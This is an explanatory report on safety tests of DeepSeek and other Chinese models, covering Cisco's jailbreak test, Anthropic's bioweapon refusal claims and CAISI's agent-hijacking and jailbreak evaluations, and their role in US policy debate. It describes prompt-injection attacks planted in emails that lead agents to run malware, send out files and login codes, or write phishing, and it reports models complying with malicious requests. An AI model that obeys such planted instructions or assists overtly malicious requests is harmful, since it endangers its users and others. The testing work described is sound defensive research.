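# Safety tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models, and their use in the debate over American restraint

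## Why do safety tests of Chinese models bear on American restraint?

Since January 2025, companies, academic researchers and governments have tested whether AI models built in China refuse dangerous requests, and how easily outsiders can manipulate them. Most of the testers found that safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, were weaker than in the leading American models. The results have since entered an American policy dispute over whether American developers should exercise restraint, which means delaying a model, limiting it or adding safeguards to it, by choice or under a legal duty, even when this weakens their competitive position. Some people in that dispute cite weak Chinese safeguards as a reason against restraint, while others cite them as a reason for it.

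### The developers and their open weights

Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek is the best known. It released its R1 model in January 2025, and by September downloads of its models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000%, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI is the AI testing centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July investors valued it at about $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models.

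All four publish the weights of many of their models. A language model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone may download, run and alter an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model, such as the main GPT and Claude models, only through its developer's service or an authorised host. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and the model's history to itself.

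Chinese laboratories give weights away largely for commercial reasons. American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022, so a company like Moonshot can build a strong model and then lack the hardware to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets outside hosting companies run the model on computers they have already paid for, while the developer continues to sell its own access. American companies publish weights too. Meta did much to popularise the practice with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families but keep their most capable systems closed.

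Publishing a model's weights makes its safeguards a matter of public concern, because the developer loses most of its control over the model. The developer of a closed model can later add a filter, suspend an abusive customer or withdraw the model, but none of this is possible for published weights that others have already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy becomes responsible for access controls and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. In August 2026, Z.ai itself held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. The company had found the model highly capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

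### Safeguards and the ways around them

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI assistant, and one pupil asks it to forge a note from his mother excusing him from gym. Developers train their models to decline such requests. A response that declines is called a refusal, and the trained tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard, which is stored in the weights. The school might also run a filter that scans each request and blocks attempts at forgery before they reach the model. This filter would be a system-level safeguard. It is part of the service around the model, so somebody who downloads the weights does not get it.

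The pupil might try again by asking for a scene from a play in which a mother reads such a note aloud. If the assistant writes the scene and includes the note, the pupil has found a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as email or a calendar. It has to read whatever those tools bring in, so an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions there. For example, a pupil might email a teacher a message telling any AI that reads it to cancel Friday's gym class. If the teacher asks her agent to summarise her inbox and it cancels the class, the pupil has hijacked it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more serious attacks, which aim to make agents leak a user's private data or download and run malicious code. A jailbreaker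 is the model's own user and usually means to harm, or at least deceive, somebody else, whereas the victim of a hijacking is often the user. A business choosing an agent therefore has a selfish reason to care about hijacking, but may have no such reason to care about refusals.

Testers express both kinds of weakness as an attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks or hijackings that work. If the pupil plants twenty such messages and the agent acts on five, the rate is 25%. A compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Both rates depend on the requests and attacks the tester chose, so neither is a fixed property of the model. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, for instance, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each model and task. It then ran a separate test in which an automated system searched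 for new attacks tailored to the model.

A further difficulty is that a model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter. Methods for removing refusal training exist, and CAISI (2026) states that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. CAISI therefore treats its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model, because a person prepared to modify it can do at least as well as one who only writes prompts.

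Refusal tests on open-weight models still have some use, because plenty of people use a downloaded model as it comes, and many more use a copy run by a hosting company. The weakness comes from the model's openness, not its nationality, so it applies equally to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

### Four things the tests measure

Safety tests of Chinese models measure at least four things: what a model can do, what it refuses to do, how well it resists manipulation, and whether it repeats a state's narratives. News reports often describe these as a single quantity, "safety".

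Capability is the most developed of these measurements. CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability exactly matches a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fits the abilities to a large table of results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points mean tenfold odds of success. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, CAISI put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, and estimated that DeepSeek trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put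 the model level with American ones only about two months old. That gap matters a good deal for anyone who wants to know how much time American developers have in hand. The evaluation contained no safeguard results at all, so nobody could learn from it whether V4 Pro would help with a cyberattack.

A single model can refuse one kind of harmful request and comply with another. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but refused none of ten tasks that asked it to act as an agent and develop software exploits step by step. The wording may explain much of this difference, since the first set of requests clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Refusal rates also don't measure competence. CAISI's biology test scores whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a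 model can score badly even if its answers are wrong.

The best evidence that resistance to manipulation is separate from capability comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI analysed the data with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's testing body) and several AI companies. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not consistently track capability. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not vice versa. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack, or that any frontier model is safe from hijacking.

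The test for state narratives differs most from the others. CAISI asks models political questions and counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agree with. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A reader might reasonably object to using such a model for news. But the score doesn't measure whether the model would explain how to make a poison, and CAISI published no safeguard results for it.

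Politicians and journalists easily conflate these measurements, even though a weak result on one is poor evidence of a weak result on another. They do so partly because the testers report the results together. The public summary of the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered performance, price, hijacking, jailbreaks, party narratives and worldwide adoption in one list.

### The American testing body

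CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, produced most of the government results above. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST in 2023 without regulatory powers, according to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name, dropping "safety" and adding "innovation". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

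The technical work continued after the change. CAISI signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates both American and foreign models for what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements in 2026. But Lutnick also directed CAISI to assess "adversary" AI systems and look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, to assess the state of international competition, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the evaluations, and CAISI responded with its DeepSeek report in September 2025.

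CAISI therefore tests Chinese models on behalf of a department that openly wants American ones to win. When the DeepSeek report came out, NIST printed a statement from Lutnick above the findings, saying they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to read the methods closely and perhaps to discount the press releases, but it is a weaker reason to distrust the measurements, because CAISI has also published results that do not suit the department. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

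The centre has since changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). By October 12 the testing body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Its mandate repeats the 2025 text nearly word for word, with "SI" for "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The evaluations of Chinese models up to July 2026 all carry the older name, CAISI. The administration also planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to the news site The Information, as relayed by Reuters. This would bring the testers closer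 to the people who make AI policy.

### The competition argument

American developers lead their Chinese rivals by only months, and restraint makes them lose time, money or customers. Chinese developers who avoid these losses will close the gap, and users around the world will turn to their models. American restraint would then weaken the United States without making dangerous AI less common.

That argument doesn't depend on safety tests. Trump made a version of it in September 2026, when he backed industry self-regulation and promised to keep the American lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The safety findings add a reason to care who wins. If Chinese models have worse safeguards than American ones, each user who switches to a Chinese model adds some risk to other people.

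In the DeepSeek evaluation's starkest comparison, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American reference models answered 8%. These figures rank the models, but whether an American company should hold back depends on what would happen if it did, which they don't measure.

How much restraint would set American developers back depends on its form. A year-long pause could use up an eight-month lead, but a two-week delay could not, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may lose a developer very few customers. It also matters how much harm the weaker safeguards let through. Researchers call the improvement that a model makes to a person's ability to do harm its uplift, and a model that answers everything but knows little provides little uplift. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other available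 models and tools already pose. People can already download GLM-5.2, so an American developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards would need to estimate its marginal risk, which depends on how much more it can do than GLM-5.2.

Another assumption is that Chinese developers will carry on as they are whatever American developers do. That may be right, but a jailbreak test cannot settle it, because it is a claim about how developers will behave. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, it also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users and to widen access in stages. The reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that its announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's limited-access scheme for its Mythos model.

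## What did Cisco and Anthropic report about DeepSeek R1 in early 2025?

The competition argument depends on evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, and two American companies supplied some of the earliest within weeks of R1's release. On January 31, 2025, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published a test of how often jailbreaks worked across many kinds of harm. In an interview published five days later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in his company's tests on biological weapons. Anthropic at first gave no numbers.

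### Cisco's 50 requests

The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours that researchers use to compare models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists HarmBench's seven categories: cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Every failure counts the same, although helping with a chemical weapon is much worse than reproducing a copyrighted text.

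The team ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each request, used software to detect refusals, and had people verify the successes. They set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero so that they could reproduce the results. The assessment cost less than $50.

The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests to R1, an attack success rate of 100%. Singer and colleagues defined this rate as the percentage of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, so a model that refused several attempts at a request before complying would still have failed on it. The rate doesn't measure how R1 would have answered direct requests, because the program was trying to get around its refusals. An attack counted as a success if the model complied, even if its answer was wrong.

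The team ran the same test on five American models. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* and Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported the scores, from which the number of successful jailbreaks can be calculated.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Requests jailbroken (of 50) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 50 | 100% |
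| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 32 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 13 | 26% |

ITPro printed 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well, but this must be an error. It also reported that jailbreaks worked on 87.5% of the cybercrime requests to Claude and 26.24% of the others, so the overall rate has to lie between those two numbers. Capacity's figure of 36% does, and it agrees with the range SecurityWeek gave.

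### An American model at 96%

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1, refusing two of the 50 requests while R1 refused none. If the two models were equally weak and two refusals fell at random among their 100 results, both would land on the same model about half the time, so the test can't show that Llama was safer than R1. GPT-4o's seven refusals are harder to attribute to chance, but it wasn't well protected either, since a $50 exercise could jailbreak it on the other 43 requests.

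Singer and colleagues wrote that the other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance". That is literally true of Llama, which resisted two requests. But nationality is a poor guide to these scores. The American models differed by as much as 70 percentage points, and two from the same company, OpenAI, were 60 points apart, whereas R1 was only four points worse than the weakest American model. The two worst models were also the only two with open weights, although comparing open models with closed ones is also problematic.

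The result does support the narrower claim that R1 was far easier to jailbreak than the best-protected American models of the time, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone choosing between R1 and o1-preview for a customer-service chatbot had good reason to care about that difference, but it had no bearing on a choice between R1 and Llama.

Much of the coverage left out the models in the middle of the table. Dyos's Fortune article, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025), reported o1-preview's score but no other American result. The Internet Governance Project's *The Frontier Illusion* (2025) also named only o1, even though it argues against alarm over DeepSeek. CX Today was more careful and noted that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Some commenters on Cisco's post made the same point.

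*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contained a worse error. It said that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but those were the attacks' success rates. GPT-4o had blocked 14% and Gemini 36%, so the mistake made GPT-4o, one of the weakest models in the test, look like one of the strongest. CSIS recommended that Trump ban DeepSeek, partly for other reasons such as its handling of user data.

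### Why R1 did so badly

Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". They meant reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards; chain-of-thought, in which it works through a problem in steps before answering; and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. ITPro cautioned that no direct evidence linked these methods to the result.

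The scores don't fit the suggestion well. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the best score, while Llama, which was not a reasoning model, did nearly as badly as R1. Developers' effort on refusals seems likely to have mattered more than how they taught their models to reason, though the test wasn't designed to settle this.

The Internet Governance Project offered a different explanation, that latecomers to an industry concentrate on price and performance first, as new carmakers do, and take longer to achieve reliability and safety. This is plausible for DeepSeek but doesn't explain Llama, because Meta was hardly a latecomer.

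Cisco's figures for R1 are dated, and testers, including Cisco's own researchers, have examined later models differently. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026) warned that a single success rate from one-off prompts may not be enough to base security decisions on. When they let the attacker continue the conversation, the success rate rose from 18.1% to 73.4% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.7% to 24.7% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The ranking of the models also changed. The difference between R1's 100% and a 2026 score is therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

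### Tests by other security companies

Several smaller companies tested R1 at about the same time. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025) reported that 45% of its harmful-content tests and 78% of its cybersecurity tests got past the model's safeguards. AppSOC put R1 through 6,400 tests and found a widespread lack of guardrails, according to ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025). ITPro also reported that Wallarm had jailbroken a DeepSeek model, and Gizmodo mentioned a further test by Adversa AI. These companies are in the security business, and so is Cisco, which likened its method to the one in its AI Defense product and urged businesses to use third-party guardrails. The similar conclusions of several firms are some evidence that the results are broadly right, but the exact numbers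 deserve little weight because alarming results help sell security products.

Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, whereas Cisco's scores for R1 and o1-preview give a ratio of a little under four. CSIS later wrote that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely to be "exploited by cybercriminals" than other AI models. This was probably Enkrypt AI's figure, but Enkrypt AI had counted a model's outputs in a test, not crimes, and had compared R1 only with o1.

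### Anthropic's claim about biological weapons

In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei said its people seemed like talented engineers and that they should take the risks of AI seriously. He said Anthropic runs national-security evaluations to check whether models can supply bioweapons knowledge that is not readily available through a Google search or in an ordinary textbook. According to Amodei, DeepSeek's model had performed worse than almost any other Anthropic had examined, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out such knowledge.

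He then told Schneider, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

Amodei described the test as a measure of capability, but the result he gave was about refusals. His remark about danger suggests he thought DeepSeek's model, like others at the time, had too little knowledge to help somebody much in making a weapon.

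Anthropic (2025) put the claim in writing on March 6, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. It wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. This is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", since it allows for some refusals. In the same sentence, Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek did not show "direct national security-relevant capabilities". It cited the episode to argue for more government testing.

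Just before this, the submission reported that Anthropic's own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had confirmed this in exercises with the American and British government testers. By Anthropic's own account, then, Claude could provide more worrying information than R1 in early 2025, though R1 was more likely to provide what it had.

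### The numbers that came later

Anthropic described the risk in stronger terms in June 2025, when its co-founder and head of policy testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Clark (2025) said that systems from companies like DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks" but lack the interventions that Anthropic and others use to reduce them. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the March submission, which reported no direct national-security-relevant capabilities in DeepSeek and worrying ones in Claude.

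Clark added that the main intervention his company could detect in the Chinese systems was training to conform to party doctrine. Even that training was easy to get around in DeepSeek's chatbot. Dyos reported that the chatbot avoided a question about the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 but accurately answered a lightly disguised version.

After the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens sent Clark written questions. In one, she wrote that R1 answered clearly malicious questions with minimal refusal, while American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark (2025) replied on September 10, in *Questions for the Record*, with the first figures Anthropic had given for the claim. They concerned R1-0528, an update DeepSeek had released in May. Anthropic had asked it 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which specialists had rated "concerning".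 R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

These figures support Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek's model refused less often, but not Stevens's description of Claude. R1-0528 answered 83% of the questions, while the Claude models answered 46% and 50%. A developer might reasonably decide that some of the questions were acceptable, because knowledge about pathogens is useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. But Clark didn't explain the Claude results or say whether Claude was running with any filters during the test.

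The sample was also small. With four refusals out of 24, the true refusal rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The gap between R1-0528 and Claude is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figures are also for the May update, so they can't confirm that the model Amodei spoke about in February had no blocks at all.

### How far the claim can be trusted

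In February and March Anthropic published no prompts, scores or comparison figures. In September it published the refusal counts, but not the questions or answers. It had a good reason to keep the questions private, because detailed questions about weaponization could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the number of questions asked in the first test, the share that R1 refused, or the names of the other models. Without those details, no outsider can check whether DeepSeek's model did worse than "basically any model" Anthropic had tested.

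Anthropic also never said how many of R1's answers were correct, so the only evidence about uplift is indirect. It suggests the uplift was small. Clark wrote that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", and that R1-0528 had performed about as well as the original R1 in biodefence evaluations. The original had lagged behind American models on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of scientific understanding. Clark also warned that uninhibited models like R1-0528 could help malicious users with their work. This warning can be consistent with his view of the national security risks if the help was modest or if those users could get it elsewhere.

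So the worry was mainly about later models. A researcher who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI argued in Lawfare that companies' own testing teams had cleared earlier leading models as too weak for extreme harms, but that people could no longer count on AI being too weak to be dangerous. If a developer that leaves refusals out of a weak model does the same with a capable one, the harm could be very large. R1's results were a reason to watch what DeepSeek did next, but weaker evidence that R1 itself was dangerous.

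Enkrypt AI found R1 3.5 times as likely as o1 and Claude 3 Opus to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This agrees with Anthropic's finding on refusals, though Enkrypt sells AI safeguards and the category is much broader than biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared R1-0528 with American models on cyberattacks. Its PACEBench test ranges from exploiting single known flaws to carrying out a complete attack against active defences. R1-0528 scored 0.133, the best result among the open models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.417. These scores don't show whether R1's answers on biology were accurate, but they fit Anthropic's judgement that the R1 models were less capable than Claude.

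Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek. Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that what was new about R1 was the arrival of "a new competitor", and at the time he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. One Chinese WeChat account agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people who used it as a shield for "technological hegemony", according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*. Another called Amodei a long-time rival of China's AI industry and accused him of double standards.

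Their suspicion is reasonable and a good reason to want the missing details. Still, a company that only wanted to frighten people would probably not have said its rival's model wasn't dangerous, or revealed that its own models answered about half of the worrying questions. Those admissions make it easier to believe the basic finding that R1 seldom refused.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about Cisco's test, Dyos reported, and the replies to Amodei that ChinaTalk collected came from commentators, not the company. DeepSeek did act on at least one security report that winter. Researchers extracted the hidden instructions that govern how its model behaves and notified the company, which fixed the problem, according to SecurityWeek.

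## What did the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek find?

Until the autumn of 2025, the public evidence about DeepSeek's safeguards came largely from companies that sold security products or rival models. CAISI published its own evaluation on September 30. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering agent hijacking, jailbreaks, Chinese Communist Party narratives and capability. According to NIST, some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

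The DeepSeek models were the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, which came out in August and was the most capable of the three. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

CAISI compared DeepSeek with different American models depending on what it was measuring. For its headline figure on hijacking, it used only GPT-5 and Opus 4, which it classed as frontier models. For its jailbreaking figure, it used "U.S. reference models", a group that seems to have included gpt-oss as well. For cost, it used only GPT-5-mini.

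### How the hijacking test worked

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes the method behind tests of this kind. The testers started from AgentDojo, an open-source framework built at ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools in simulated settings, such as an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud files.

In each trial, the tester gives the agent a harmless task from a user, such as finding out what time a meeting starts, and hides an attacker's harmful task in something the agent will read while doing it, such as an email about the meeting. When the agent opens that email, the text joins the developer's instructions and the user's request in a single input, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey and which are only information. If the agent completes the attacker's task, the tester counts a successful hijacking.

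AgentDojo's original attacks left out some of the most serious kinds, so CAISI added three. One was an instruction to download a program from an untrusted address and run it, which would let an attacker take control of the user's computer. Another was an instruction to send all the user's cloud files to a stranger. The third was an instruction to email everyone the user was due to meet that day, with a supposed link to meeting notes.

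The DeepSeek evaluation covered similar harms, all in simulation. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links. They also downloaded and ran malware and sent out users' login credentials.

### "12 times more likely"

Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so either of the others would have compared worse.

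Press accounts of the full report give some rates for individual attacks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send a two-factor login code to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none, according to *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review).

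These rates are more informative than the ratio. A hijacking rate can't exceed 100%, so if R1-0528's average rate was 12 times the American one, the American rate was at most 8.3%. But the ratio would be 12 whether the rates were 60% and 5% or 1.2% and 0.1%. If a company's agent read 1,000 emails containing hidden attacks, choosing the more vulnerable model would lead to 550 extra hijackings in the first case and about 11 in the second.

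A ratio also depends on whether it compares failures or successes. R1 resisted 63% of the login-code attacks and the American models resisted 96%, a gap of 33 percentage points. This means R1 was about nine times as likely to fail, but also that the American models were about one and a half times as likely to succeed. The failure rates for the phishing attack can't be compared as a ratio because the American models' rate was zero.

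"On average" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the average of the ratios or the ratio of the average rates. For example, one attack might work 40% of the time on a DeepSeek model and 10% on an American model, and another might work 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 4 and 20, which average 12, but the average rates are 30% and 5.5%, a ratio of about 5.5. An average of ratios gives great weight to attacks that rarely work on the American model.

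The difference was also large in absolute terms, at least for the login-code and phishing attacks. It would be unsafe to let R1 or V3.1 read email from strangers and act on it without further protection.

### How secure were the American agents?

Even a rate of 4% can be unsafe, because an attacker can send more than one email. In its January 2025 work, CAISI tried five attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the attacks worked 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

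The advantage of a more secure agent shrinks when the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 4% chance of success would work at least once in 25 tries about 64% of the time. The true figure is lower because attempts on the same model are not independent. In CAISI's experiment, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% with repeated attempts, and it would probably have risen further if they had been independent.

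The result also depends on the quality of the attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which worked only 11% of the time. CAISI and the British government's testers then developed new attacks for that model on some of the workspace tasks. When they tried these on other workspace tasks, the strongest worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging settings, which they weren't designed for. The low success rates against American models in the DeepSeek evaluation therefore apply only to the attacks used, and a determined attacker might do much better.

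Averages also don't show how much harm each attack would do. One of the five attacks on Claude only sent a harmless email to a stranger. Another rarely worked, but when it did, it stole the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. The average behind the 12-fold figure has the same weakness if it weights every attack equally.

### 94% against 8%

CAISI's jailbreak test used overtly malicious requests that a model could not easily mistake for legitimate research, on subjects including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. When CAISI combined these requests with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models responded to 8%.

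Ticong reported ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range excludes R1-0528's overall rate of 94%, so it presumably comes from a different breakdown of the results, or Ticong rounded it loosely. The gap is more than 80 percentage points on either set of figures, which is too large for rounding to matter.

The ratio of 94 to 8 is about 12, almost the same as in the hijacking test. But most of the login-code attacks on R1 failed, while nearly all the jailbreaks worked on R1-0528.

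The 94% figure for R1-0528 is best read as a measure of how often the model complied, not of how useful its answers were. In a 2026 version of the test, CAISI had AI models judge whether each answer fully complied with the request.

CAISI's result is consistent with the earlier ones from Cisco and Anthropic. Cisco used an automated search for jailbreaks, while CAISI used a well-known technique. CAISI's result is worrying in a different way because such a technique takes no skill to find. Because the tests differed, the drop from 100% for R1 in Cisco's test to 94% for R1-0528 in CAISI's is not evidence that DeepSeek had improved its safeguards.

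Two Claude models had answered about half of Anthropic's biological-weapons questions, far above the American models' 8% in CAISI's test. The most likely explanation is that a legitimate researcher might also ask Anthropic's questions, whereas CAISI's were openly malicious. American safeguards look very strong against openly malicious requests but fairly weak against those that could be legitimate, while DeepSeek's look weak against both.

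### What gpt-oss shows about open weights

Cisco's test couldn't show whether open weights explained the worst scores better than country of origin did. CAISI's evaluation helps separate the two explanations because it included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model.

CAISI found that gpt-oss, an open-weight model, resisted jailbreaks clearly better than the DeepSeek models, which assisted with a majority of the malicious requests. Neither gpt-oss nor the American frontier models did so. A developer can evidently publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse most openly malicious requests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. He is right that it left out Llama and Mistral, but it did include gpt-oss.

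The evidence on hijacking is weaker. The 12-fold figure excludes gpt-oss from the American models. CAISI found that gpt-oss matched or exceeded the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so it may only have tied with R1-0528. In that case, if GPT-5 and Opus 4 were hijacked 1% of the time on average, R1-0528 and gpt-oss would each have been hijacked 12% of the time. The average for all three American models would then be about 4.7%, and R1-0528 would be only 2.6 times as likely as that group to follow a malicious instruction. The true ratio could be much higher, because gpt-oss may have done better than R1-0528. But the 12-fold figure doesn't help a buyer who needs an open-weight model, because that buyer needs a comparison between DeepSeek and gpt-oss.

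### Capability

CAISI reprinted many of the capability scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
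| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
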